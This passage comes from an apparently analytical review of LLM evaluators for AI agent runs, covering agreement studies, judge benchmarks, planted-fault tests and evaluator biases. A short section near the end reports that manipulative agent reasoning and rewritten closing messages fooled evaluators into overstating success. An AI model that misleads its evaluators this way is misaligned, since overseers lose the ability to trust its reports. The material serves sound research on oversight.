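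In the study by Jang and colleagues, four annotators each labelled a different set of 26 to 47 runs. The evaluator's kappa with each annotator ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Because no run had two annotators, this variation could come from differences between the annotators or between the runs.

All 128 runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. Kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. These samples are small (the interval for Gemini is roughly 0.2 to 0.8), but they give some reason to doubt that agreement measured on one agent's runs holds for another's.

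Jang and colleagues also tried five other evaluators on the original 128 runs, with kappas from 0.51 to 0.79. GPT-5.4, the larger version of the model they had chosen, had the lowest kappa. It failed 27 runs that people had passed but passed only one that people had failed. The published counts imply that people failed 76 runs, so GPT-5.4 caught 75 of them. (One of the paper's tables gives a human pass rate that doesn't fit these counts.) GPT-5.4 was also the harshest evaluator in the comparison by Ma and colleagues. A larger model won't necessarily agree with people better, but a team that mainly wants to avoid missing failures might still choose GPT-5.4.

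Wang and colleagues collected over 67,000 human labels, far more than the others, and the labelling took more than 5,000 hours. Each task had an annotator and a reviewer. The reviewer labelled the run before seeing the annotator's work, so the team could measure human agreement on the whole dataset instead of a small sample. The resulting kappas measure agreement fairly as long as the annotator's labels were also recorded before the reviewer's feedback.

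### Whether concrete questions are easier to judge

Evaluators may agree with people more about outcomes and concrete criteria than about individual steps and reasons. The evidence for weaker agreement is clearest for reasons. Annotators found GPT-OSS's explanation inadequate in 112 of the 362 cases (31%) where the model, at high effort, had flagged the right step.

Agreement was also higher for whole runs than for single criteria in the studies by Ning and colleagues and Jang and colleagues. Whole runs aren't necessarily easier to judge, because if a run has already failed two criteria, an evaluator can misjudge a third and still give the right overall verdict. Jang and colleagues attribute their lower kappa for criteria to chance agreement, since people marked 67% of the criteria as satisfied. By the kappa formula, this accounts for only about a third of the gap between 0.77 for runs and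 0.69 for criteria.

They also sorted the disagreements by type of criterion. The evaluator made no errors on 29 criteria about tapping or scrolling, and they call it perfectly reliable on such actions. But zero errors in 29 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, and the evaluator had an error rate of 11.5% on opening an app, which is just as visible. Across all criteria about visible actions, its error rate was about 11%, compared with 15% for criteria about identifying, reporting or summarising something, a small difference in the expected direction.

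Jang and colleagues tested an evaluator that judged each step separately, and its kappa was only 0.61 for whole runs and 0.51 for criteria. It marked a criterion as satisfied if any step seemed to satisfy it. Under this rule, a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a criterion at each step becomes about 26% over 30 steps. The step-by-step evaluator wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the evaluator that read the whole run. Its low kappa may therefore come mainly from the rule for combining steps, so it is poor evidence of how well the evaluator judges individual steps.

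Wang and colleagues offer a better test, because their evaluator answered four questions about the same steps. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, which gives the rarer answer equal weight. Each question after the first counts only where the previous answer was right.

| Question about the step | Kappa between people | F1, people | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
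| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 0.99 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Was that subgoal feasible? | 0.85 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The evaluator came close to people on two of these questions and fell far behind on the other two, so judging a single step isn't difficult in itself. The screen usually shows whether the agent has completed a subgoal, but to judge feasibility, the evaluator has to consider possibilities that the agent didn't try, such as an option in a submenu that the agent never opened.

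Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. People agreed slightly less on them, but their kappas were still around 0.85, so subjectivity seems unlikely to be the main cause of a 30-point gap. More reasoning didn't help with feasibility either. GPT-5.6 Sol judged subgoals infeasible 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 15.3% for people.

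It therefore seems useful to separate what the record shows from what the evaluator has to imagine. In the refund desk example, "did the payment tool return an error?" is a better question than "was paying a reasonable next step?", although both are about the same step.

### Whether evaluators can stand in for people

The benchmark papers generally conclude that their evaluators are reliable enough to replace human scoring, and the practical case for doing so is good. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators needed 5 to 20 hours for each task. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the whole set for about $250 and came within three points of human accuracy on the share of subgoals completed. When Ma and colleagues had three evaluators from different companies score ten agents, the rankings were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99.

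Most of the samples are small. With 100 runs, a kappa of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.85. Ma and colleagues also chose their main evaluator partly because it did well on those 100 runs, so its score on them is probably a little too high.

The teams usually wrote the tasks, the criteria and the evaluator's instructions, and asked annotators to apply the same standard. This is the right way to test whether a model can apply a standard, but it doesn't test whether the standard matches what a user would call a failure. If the criteria omit something important, the annotators and the evaluator can agree perfectly while both overlooking it.

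These objections matter less for ranking agents than for measuring how often they succeed. An evaluator that is too strict with every agent lowers all the scores but can leave the order intact. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus came first under all three evaluators, but its success rate was 48.8%, 53.5% or 58.5% depending on the evaluator. Estimating the true rate requires correcting for the evaluator's errors. Even a ranking can be wrong when two agents are close and the evaluator is less accurate on one of them, which the results of Jang and colleagues suggest can happen.

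None of these checks used live work in which faults are rare. Human annotators marked more than half of the runs as failures in both Ma and colleagues' sample and Jang and colleagues' sample. If an evaluator had the same recall and false-alarm rate as Claude 4.5 Sonnet on work where 5% of runs are faulty, its kappa would fall from 0.71 to about 0.20, and only about one in six of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

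## Benchmarks and planted-fault tests

Each of those validation studies used its own runs, so a kappa of 0.94 in one and 0.71 in another doesn't show which evaluator is better. A benchmark tests many evaluators on the same labelled runs. In most benchmarks, people read the runs and labelled them. In a planted-fault test, researchers deliberately break correct runs, so they know every label in advance.

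### Judging whether a run succeeded

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built *AgentRewardBench* from 1,302 runs by web agents on five existing test suites. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether it succeeded, whether it had side effects and whether the agent repeated itself. Wang and colleagues, who later built the similar MobileJudgeBench for phone agents, report that AgentRewardBench compared 12 evaluators and that experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time in the one subset where this was measured. AgentRewardBench's main metric is precision, the share of runs accepted by the evaluator as successful that really succeeded. This suits a developer who wants to train an agent on its own successes, because every wrongly accepted run becomes a bad training example.

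According to *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), AgentRewardBench showed that fixed rules often rejected valid runs that took an unexpected route. Language models tended instead to accept too many runs and to miss details in long ones. The 292 web runs that Subramanian used came from this benchmark. The best evaluators there recognised success well but detected side effects poorly, so skill at judging success is weak evidence that an evaluator will notice other faults.

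MobileJudgeBench has 931 runs by four agents on Android phones, covering 289 tasks and 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run separately, agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their differences by discussion. They judged 492 runs successful and 439 failed, so an evaluator that accepted everything would be right 52.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with five models each:

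| Method | What the evaluator reads | Accuracy, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9% to 90.9% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps and scrolls marked | 80.1% to 90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its screen elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8% to 89.3% |
| AndroidArena | A text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0% to 88.2% |
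| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4% to 83.8% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against subgoals that the model lists first | 78.1% to 83.7% |

The best evaluator was the simple method with Gemini 3 Flash. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught about 85% of the failed runs and rejected about 4% of the successful ones.

The simple method was the most accurate with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that elaborate methods don't reliably help. This is a good reason to try a simple method first, but the comparison was a little unfair to the other methods. SPA-Bench's method ran without its first stage, which compares the final screen with hand-written descriptions that exist only for SPA-Bench's own tasks. AgentRewardBench's method was designed for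 web pages. The team also wrote the simple method's instructions, which may match the annotators' standard unusually well.

GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and 86.6% accurate with 192 screenshots at a sixty-fourth, for about the same cost. In a separate test with only three screenshots per run, adding a list of screen elements changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Adding the agent's own reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve Qwen2.5-VL's.

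### Whether a benchmark score predicts good rankings

Developers often use evaluators to compare agents, which doesn't require judging every run correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an evaluator's scores on their benchmark predict how well it ranks agents. They treated each of the four agents on each of the six test suites as a separate entry, making 24 entries. For each of the 30 evaluators, they ranked the entries by success rate and compared this ranking with the one from human labels, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

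That gave every evaluator a ranking score. They then calculated, across the 30 evaluators, how closely each measure of accuracy on single runs tracked the ranking score:

| Measure on single runs | Correlation with ranking score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.23 to 0.30 |

Success is again the positive case, so recall here is the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepts.

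Precision can mislead because an evaluator can score highly on it by accepting only obvious successes, which penalises an agent whose successes are harder to recognise. The A3 final-state method with GPT-5-mini had a precision of 90.5%, but it rejected more than a third of the successful runs and its ranking score was 0.77. SPA-Bench's method with Qwen had a precision of only 73.3%, but it accepted nearly every successful run and its ranking score was 0.92.

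F1 leads accuracy by only 0.01, so the test doesn't show that F1 is the better of the two. It does show that a measure should count both kinds of error when the purpose is ranking. (Precision may matter more when the verdicts are used to train an agent.)

The correlations probably overstate how well a benchmark score would predict an evaluator's ability to compare agents in practice. Success rates across the 24 entries range from 14% to 89%. This wide spread makes the entries easy to order, so even the worst evaluator had a ranking score of 0.69. Part of the order also reflects which test suites are harder, whereas a developer normally compares agents on the same suite. Some correlation was also inevitable because the ranking and accuracy scores come from the same runs, so an evaluator that labelled every run correctly would rank the entries perfectly.

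### Finding the errors inside long runs

TRAIL asks for much more than a verdict on success. An evaluator has to list every error in a run, with its location and type. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 runs, most of them answering research questions from a test called GAIA and the rest repairing software from SWE-bench. Four annotators marked 841 errors. The taxonomy has three branches:

- reasoning, such as inventing a tool result, misreading one or choosing the wrong tool;
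- system execution, such as rate limits, timeouts and missing permissions;
- planning and coordination, such as forgetting the context or drifting from the goal.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total.

Researchers reviewed 63 of the annotated runs and changed the labels on 5.6% of steps in software runs and 5.3% in GAIA runs. Deshpande and colleagues take these low rates of change as a sign of high agreement. But most steps have no error, so a small share of all steps can be a large share of the faulty ones. The review changed about 62 steps, and the sample would contain about 330 faulty steps at the dataset's average rate. The reviewers also started from existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling the runs independently.

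In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, correctly identified both the location and the type of 18.3% of errors in GAIA runs and 5.0% in software runs. It located 54.6% and 23.8% of errors respectively, whether or not it got the type right. Length was part of the difficulty, as the raw software runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the models couldn't read them at all. OpenAI's o3 located 53.5% of errors in GAIA runs with high reasoning effort and 33.1% with low. The paper says all its measures fell as effort fell, but o3's joint score for location and type was slightly higher at medium effort (10.4%) than at high (9.2%).

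The models tested on TRAIL are old, and later ones would presumably do better. But the newer models tested on TRAVERSE still struggled to locate faults exactly, finding the first mistake in fewer than a third of faulty software and terminal runs.

Jia and colleagues obtained much higher figures on TRAIL by dividing the work. Their system, Agent GPA (for goal, plan and action), uses several prompted evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of problem. One checks whether the agent chose suitable tools, for example, and another checks whether it called them correctly. They also shortened the runs by removing messages that the raw logs repeat. On 59 GAIA runs with 281 annotated errors, evaluators based on Claude 4 Sonnet did as follows:

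| Evaluator | Errors identified | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator with TRAIL's instructions | 54% | 31% |
| The same, with a description of the agent system | 55% | 49% |
| Specialised evaluators together | 95% | 86% |

The 86% isn't comparable with Gemini's 18.3%, because the specialised evaluators didn't have to name TRAIL's error type. People also judged whether an evaluator had identified each error. They credited the tool-calling evaluator with identifying 96.9% of the errors it was meant to find, while an automated check of the same prompt gave 78.6%.

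Specialisation is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The specialised prompts included one or two labelled examples from the other half of the GAIA runs. An error also counted as identified if any of the evaluators caught it, so the specialised group had several chances to catch each error. A fairer comparison would give the single evaluator the same examples and let it read each run as many times as the group did.

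The results also leave the number of false alarms unclear. Jia and colleagues report precision, the share of flags that were correct, of 37% to 88% for the specialised evaluators, but these figures seem to cover only the 281 annotated errors and to omit any flag that matched none of them. For example, the tool-calling evaluator was meant to catch 128 of the 281 errors. Its published scores imply that it caught 124 of these and also flagged 17 that belonged to other evaluators, which gives a precision of 124/141, or 87.9%. It correctly left 136 errors to the others, so its accuracy across the 281 errors is (124 + 136)/281, or 92.5%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published accuracy of all six evaluators in the results.

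Jia and colleagues note that some unmatched flags were real errors the annotators had missed, which is believable given how many labels the earlier review changed. But without a count of the unmatched flags, a developer can't know how much reading it would take to find 95% of the errors. TRAIL also isn't well suited to measuring false alarms on whole runs, because only about four of its 148 runs are free of errors.

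### Choosing the better of two runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, in which an evaluator compares two runs on the same request with the same tools and picks the better one. It covers refusing harmful requests, coping without a suitable tool, carrying out complex plans and recovering from errors. About 70% of the runs are natural, and the rest contain planted faults, such as a dropped constraint, a wrong number or repeated attempts at a failing call. Some planted faults are small edits to the text of a good run that leave its tool calls and results unchanged, so an evaluator can't reject the worse run for being short or badly formatted.

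Models supplied the labels. Three scored each run from 1 to 5, and a fourth compared the two runs in each pair. The team kept only pairs where the comparison agreed with the scores. Two people then judged 291 pairs, and their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the models' labels. Discarding the disputed pairs probably favours evaluators that judge much like the labelling models.

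Wang and colleagues tested reward models that return only a score, reward models that write out their reasoning, and prompted evaluators. All three kinds had substantial difficulty, and their accuracy fell sharply on long runs. As with other preference labels, the run labelled better in a pair may still be faulty.

### Planting one fault at a time

In all these benchmarks, a faulty run differs from a clean one in many ways, so it's hard to tell which difference an evaluator reacted to. Mohammadi designed the simulated refund desk to remove this uncertainty. A fixed script follows the written procedure to produce clean runs. A program then changes one thing in a run and replays the altered calls in the simulation, so the tool results fit the change. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Every faulty run has a clean original and a label giving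 the exact step and type of the fault, without any human annotation.

*Paired discrimination* is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they were made from. For n pairs,

Δ = (faulty versions flagged − clean originals flagged) / n

An evaluator scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no original, and about 0 if the faults don't affect its flagging, however often it flags.

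The table shows results for the same 14-billion-parameter model in two roles. The reply-only evaluator received the customer's request and the agent's reply, and judged the reply. The step-checking evaluator received the whole run and checked each step.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
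| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

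The reply-only evaluator flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step-checking evaluator flagged none.

Without the Δ columns, the reply-only evaluator would seem to detect about three quarters of the refunds made without an eligibility check. It flagged 37 of the 50. For 34 of them, the clean original was among the 100 clean runs that it also judged. On these pairs it flagged 23 faulty versions and 23 originals, so

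Δ = (23 − 23) / 34 = 0

The two runs in each pair have the same request and reply, and the evaluator received nothing else, so it gave both runs the same verdict. Its recall came entirely from its tendency to flag refund replies, whether or not the run was faulty. The step-checking evaluator flagged all 34 faulty versions and none of the originals, for a Δ of 1.

This also explains why the reply-only evaluator's recall was much higher for the two refund faults than for the first two in the table. It flagged 23 of 34 clean refunds but only 10 of 66 clean escalations. The refund faults can be planted only where a refund is due, so all of those runs end in the kind of reply that the evaluator tended to flag even when there was no fault. Its recall alone therefore doesn't show that it was good at noticing skipped checks.

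Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same model and instructions, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, with drops of up to 54 points. Δ was still zero, so what the evaluator could detect had not changed.

Separating faults that spoil the outcome from those that don't, as many studies do, doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only evaluator had a recall of 84% on faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% on the others. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the originals leaves 39 and 5 percentage points. This remaining difference comes entirely from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

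### Why the invented promises got through

The step-checking evaluator flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although it was given everything it needed to catch them. Its instructions included the rule that a reply may contain only claims the tool results support, and its list of fault types included "unsupported claim".

The program picks each promise it plants from four fixed sentences. The evaluator flagged the one about a €10 apology voucher all 8 times it appeared, but it flagged a promise in only 1 of the 42 runs that used the other three. In one of the runs it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentions. The evaluator went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 39 of the 41 misses, the evaluator's explanation discussed the reply, and 11 of those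 explanations mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

The 18% recall therefore mostly reflects the share of runs that happened to contain the voucher sentence. Fifty runs that reuse four sentences give much less information about the effect of wording than 50 runs with different sentences would, and another set of sentences could have produced a very different recall.

Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. On most of the missed promises, all three attempts missed the fault. A separate check of each claim in the reply would be worth trying, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

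### What 100 clean runs can't establish

No false alarms in 100 clean runs sounds excellent. But if the true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, a sample of 100 would still contain no false alarms about 2.5% of the time:

(1 − 0.036)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate therefore runs from 0 to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculated what this means for precision if 5% of runs are faulty. The step-checking evaluator's recall over all six faults was 0.857. At the top of the interval, its precision would be

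(0.857 × 0.05) / (0.857 × 0.05 + 0.036 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55

For a shop with 2,000 requests and 100 faulty runs, the evaluator would catch about 86 faults and raise between 0 and 69 false alarms. Anywhere from none to nearly half of its flags could therefore be wrong, and the test can't narrow that range. The reply-only evaluator has an estimated precision of only 0.09.

A single false alarm greatly changes these estimates. The majority vote of three attempts flagged one clean run, and its estimated precision at the same base rate is 0.82 (interval 0.59 to 1.00).

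Showing that precision is at least 0.9 when 5% of runs are faulty would require an upper limit of about 0.5% on the false-alarm rate, which would take around 735 clean runs with no false alarms. Clean runs cost almost nothing in a simulation, so a test of this kind could easily include that many.

The recall of 0.857 also depends on weighting the six fault types equally. If half the faults in a shop were invented promises and the other five types split the rest equally, the same evaluator would catch only about 59% of all faults.

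### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

One objection to planted faults is that real agents fail differently. Software engineers have faced the same objection for half a century, because they plant bugs in programs to check whether their tests detect them. Mohammadi accepts the objection and provides some evidence for it.

The 14-billion-parameter model that served as the evaluator also acted as the agent in 60 runs, and a program checked these runs against eight rules and the correct outcome. The program found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped early, so the natural faults were far from an even mix of six types. However, the program can't detect invented promises or a redundant tool call used in place of the right one.

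The step-checking evaluator flagged 6 of these 13 early stops (46%), compared with 44 of 50 planted ones (88%) in the same October session. The planted runs always end with a message that the agent is looking into the request, so the work is plainly unfinished. In the seven natural runs that the evaluator missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that reads as if the request had been resolved. Thirteen runs are a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

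False alarms may also be more common on natural runs. The scripted clean runs all follow the same six steps, while real agents take detours. The step-checking evaluator flagged 4 of the 47 natural runs that the program passed. All four repeated a tool call, so some of the flags could be justified. The problem is clearer with a simple rule Mohammadi wrote, which requires the exact sequence of calls in the script. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order instead of the policy and flagged none of the scripted clean runs. But it raised 27 flags on the 47 natural runs, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

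Planting a fault can also leave clues that a real fault wouldn't. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the whole order total but its reply still states the smaller authorised amount. The model that acted as the agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. The mismatch between refund and reply could have helped the step-checking evaluator, but it can't explain the whole result, because the evaluator also caught every skipped check on a full-price order, where the two amounts are the same.

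Planted faults aren't always easier to detect than natural ones. CompliBench kept only violations that a model had failed to detect, which probably made them harder. The faults in human-labelled benchmarks aren't entirely natural either. Deshpande and colleagues gave TRAIL's software agent extra limits on output length and instructions that forced it to explore, partly to produce more errors.

The artificiality of planted faults is a good reason not to use them to predict how many faults an evaluator will catch in live work. But it does little to weaken the finding that an evaluator that sees only the reply can't detect a skipped check, because the runs with and without the check look identical to that evaluator, however artificial they are.

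The two kinds of test therefore answer different questions:

| Question | Human-labelled natural runs | Planted faults with clean originals |
|---|---|---|
| How often do real agents commit each fault? | Yes, if the runs are a random sample | No |
| How many real faults will the evaluator catch? | Yes, apart from faults that the annotators missed | Only for faults that closely resemble the planted ones |
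| Did the fault itself cause the flag? | Rarely, because the runs differ in many ways | Yes |
| Can the evaluator detect a rare but serious fault? | Only with enough examples | Yes, for the forms planted |
| How often does it flag clean work? | Yes, if the labels are complete | Only for runs like the clean originals |

A shop can get some of the benefits of both by planting faults in its own agent's runs instead of scripted ones. Its staff would first have to confirm that each original run is clean. They could then remove an eligibility check or change a refund amount, rerun the later steps and give both versions to the evaluator. The originals would contain the detours and odd phrasing of real work, and the staff could still tell from each pair whether the evaluator noticed the fault. For the early stops in Mohammadi's test, they would plant endings that sound like a resolution, because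 the evaluator missed those.

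## Systematic errors of evaluators and how to find them

Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator accepted most of the invented promises, and asking it three times didn't help. An error like this is *systematic*, because it recurs whenever the evaluator reads the same kind of case. A *random* error changes from call to call, so it tends to cancel out over many calls. If an evaluator's score for a run is wrong by b on average and varies around that average with variance σ², the expected squared error after averaging n independent calls is

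b² + σ²/n

Extra calls shrink only the second term. With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the typical error is 0.36 for one call and 0.22 for nine, and it never falls below 0.2.

Majority votes can make a systematic error worse. If each of three independent calls is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But on a kind of case where each call is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

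*GAUGE* (2026), a study of evaluators for task-oriented agents, measured random error by having an evaluator score 48 transcripts three times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.87, which means that about 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts. The agents' ranking was also stable across these repeats, with a correlation of 0.92. A GPT evaluator was less consistent in a separate test, where its five rankings of the agents correlated with each other at 0.74 on average and 0.52 at worst. A difference between two evaluators is therefore evidence of a systematic error only if it is larger than the difference between two calls to the same evaluator.

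### Strict and lenient evaluators

Evaluators tend to fail good runs when they are strict and pass bad runs when they are lenient. For MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues applied the same five judging methods with two models and collected the runs that at least four of the five methods misjudged.

| Error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL | Shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a failed run (of 439) | 18 | 71 | 17 |
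| Rejected a successful run (of 492) | 30 | 7 | 5 |

The methods differ considerably in their inputs and instructions, so the opposite patterns probably come from the models. GPT-5-mini's most common mistake, in 12 cases, was relying on the last screenshot and missing that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen was lenient mostly because it failed to check conditions. In 27 cases it missed a constraint, such as a request for the nearest car park, and in another 27 it accepted partly finished work.

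An evaluator's strictness can also vary with the task. The evaluator used by Jang and colleagues made eight errors on iOSWorld: three wrong passes on tasks within a single app and five wrong failures on tasks across several apps. That is too few to establish a pattern, but an overall error rate could hide one like this.

More screenshots seem to help with the first problem. GPT-5-mini was 87.1% accurate with three full-resolution screenshots and 91.2% with 16 smaller ones. The A3 essential-states method, which should catch missed conditions by listing the task's subgoals and checking each one, was 80.0% accurate with Qwen, against 85.7% for the simple method. The model wrote the list itself, so it may have left out the same conditions it would otherwise have overlooked.

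### Long runs

Plan-RewardBench (Wang et al.) found that evaluators' accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply for prompted evaluators, which read both runs of a pair at once, and more gradually for reward models, which score each run separately.

The result for the longest inputs probably rests on very few pairs. The longest run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, and no category averages more than about 6,600 per run, so a pair can exceed 32,000 only if at least one of its runs is exceptionally long. Sorting the runs by number of turns gives a different picture:

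| Turns in the run | Prompted evaluators | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Prompted evaluators did better on the longest runs than on the shortest. However, many of the short runs come from tasks where the agent had no suitable tool, which evaluators found hard for reasons other than length. Neither analysis separates length from the type of task.

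The refund desk could use a planted-fault test to check whether irrelevant steps make the evaluator less accurate. It would take a faulty run and its clean original, insert the same harmless order lookups into both, and see whether paired discrimination, the evaluator's ability to tell the two apart, falls. If it does, the desk could remove repeated messages before evaluation, as Jia and colleagues did, or use code to extract the steps relevant to each rule.

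### Needless tool calls and futile retries

Wang and colleagues read through the errors evaluators made on Plan-RewardBench. When no tool was needed, evaluators often preferred an agent that called tools anyway over one that answered directly. After a tool error, they tended to give credit for any retry, even one that repeated the failed call unchanged.

The paper describes these habits but doesn't report how often they occur. In the category for missing or irrelevant tools, the best evaluator chose the better run in 75.6% of the pairs. Such a bias could account for many of its errors there, but the category also includes other faults, such as invented tool results.

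The bias isn't universal. Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator did the opposite on four natural runs, flagging each one after the agent repeated a tool call. It had instructions to check every step, so explicit instructions may be enough to counter the bias, although neither study tested this.

A team could borrow definitions from the rubric that Wang and colleagues used for labelling. A call is redundant if an earlier successful result already supplied the information and the user hasn't asked for an update. A blind retry repeats a failing call with no meaningful change. Code can find exact repeats, so the evaluator only has to decide whether the agent had a reason for them. Retrying after a timeout, for instance, is often sensible.

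### Weaker judgement in some languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages. For each language, KC took ten good answers to general questions and damaged them in five ways, for example by cutting sentences, changing numbers or padding the answer with repetition. The evaluator then chose between the original and the damaged version, with each pair shown in both orders.

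| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders | Preferred the padded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 3 of 40 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 10 of 40 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 7 of 40 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 7 of 40 |

(KC reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a score that combines these measures. The scores are 0.714 and 0.550, a gap of 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.)

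The low accuracy in Swahili is plausible, but ten answers per language is a small sample. The damage may also differ between languages, because one method removes capitalised or name-like words, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. English and Swahili share an alphabet, so the 15.5-point difference between them is the fairer comparison.

KC also presents the last column as a bias towards longer answers, but padding was more misleading than average only in Hindi. In English, the evaluator preferred the padded version in 7.5% of judgements, compared with an error rate of 18.5% over all types of damage. Arabic and Swahili show the same pattern as English.

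For the weak languages, KC suggests a stronger model, human review or a vote among several evaluators, but doesn't test any of them. A shop with Swahili-speaking customers would have to label some Swahili runs and measure the evaluator's error rate on them.

### Undefined tools and wrong arguments

*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent's run. They include inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist and changing an argument, such as an order number. KC suspects that evaluators overlook such faults but reports no results.

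The evidence from the refund desk is more encouraging, since Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator caught all 50 policy requests with an invented product code. But an evaluator can only guess whether a tool exists if it isn't given a list of the available tools, and the example inputs in *BabelJudge* show the task and the tool calls but no such list.

A model's judgement shouldn't be the only check for either fault, because code can compare each call with the list of tools and their required arguments. Code can't always recognise a valid argument that is wrong for the task, such as the number of a different order by the same customer, so an evaluator still has to compare the arguments with the request.

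### The order of two runs

An evaluator that compares two runs may favour a position. KC measures this as

Δ = accuracy when the better answer comes first − accuracy when it comes second

In the four languages, Δ was between −0.08 and +0.09, which KC considers acceptable. But Δ is an average, so a preference for the first answer in some pairs can cancel a preference for the second in others. In Swahili, Δ was −0.08, yet the evaluator did not make the same choice in both orders for 52% of pairs.

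KC concludes that the Swahili verdicts depended more on order than on quality. Random error could explain most of the inconsistency, though. An evaluator that is right 66% of the time, with independent errors, makes the same choice twice in

0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55

of pairs. The observed figure of 0.48 comes from 100 pairs, so the difference could be chance. To separate the two explanations, KC would have to repeat each comparison in the same order as well as swap it.

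Prompted evaluators on Plan-RewardBench judged every pair in both orders, and their published scores average the two. This stops a constant preference for one position from raising or lowering an evaluator's score, but the paper doesn't report the size of the order effect. For its own decisions, a team can accept a preference only if it is the same in both orders and treat the other pairs as undecided, though this doubles the number of calls. Judging each run separately avoids the order effect but loses the direct comparison.

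### The agent's own account

Text can be written to mislead evaluators. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two evaluators overstated the success rate of an agent with manipulative reasoning by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Advani's rewritten closing messages reversed about a quarter of verdicts, which suggests the same weakness.

Deleting the agent's reasoning from the input doesn't always help, however. On MobileJudgeBench, including it made GPT-5-mini slightly more accurate and made no difference to Qwen. Nobody had instructed the agents being judged to mislead, so their reasoning was probably mostly useful evidence. Some faults also appear only in the reasoning, such as an unchecked assumption that happens to be right.

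A reasonable compromise is to judge each run twice, once with the agent's account of what it did and once without. If the verdict is favourable only with the account, a person or a second evaluator can check whether any tool result supports what the agent said.

### Self-preference

Self-preference means an evaluator rates output from its own model or model family above equally good output from other models. It's difficult to measure because when a GPT evaluator gives GPT agents the highest scores, those agents may have performed best.

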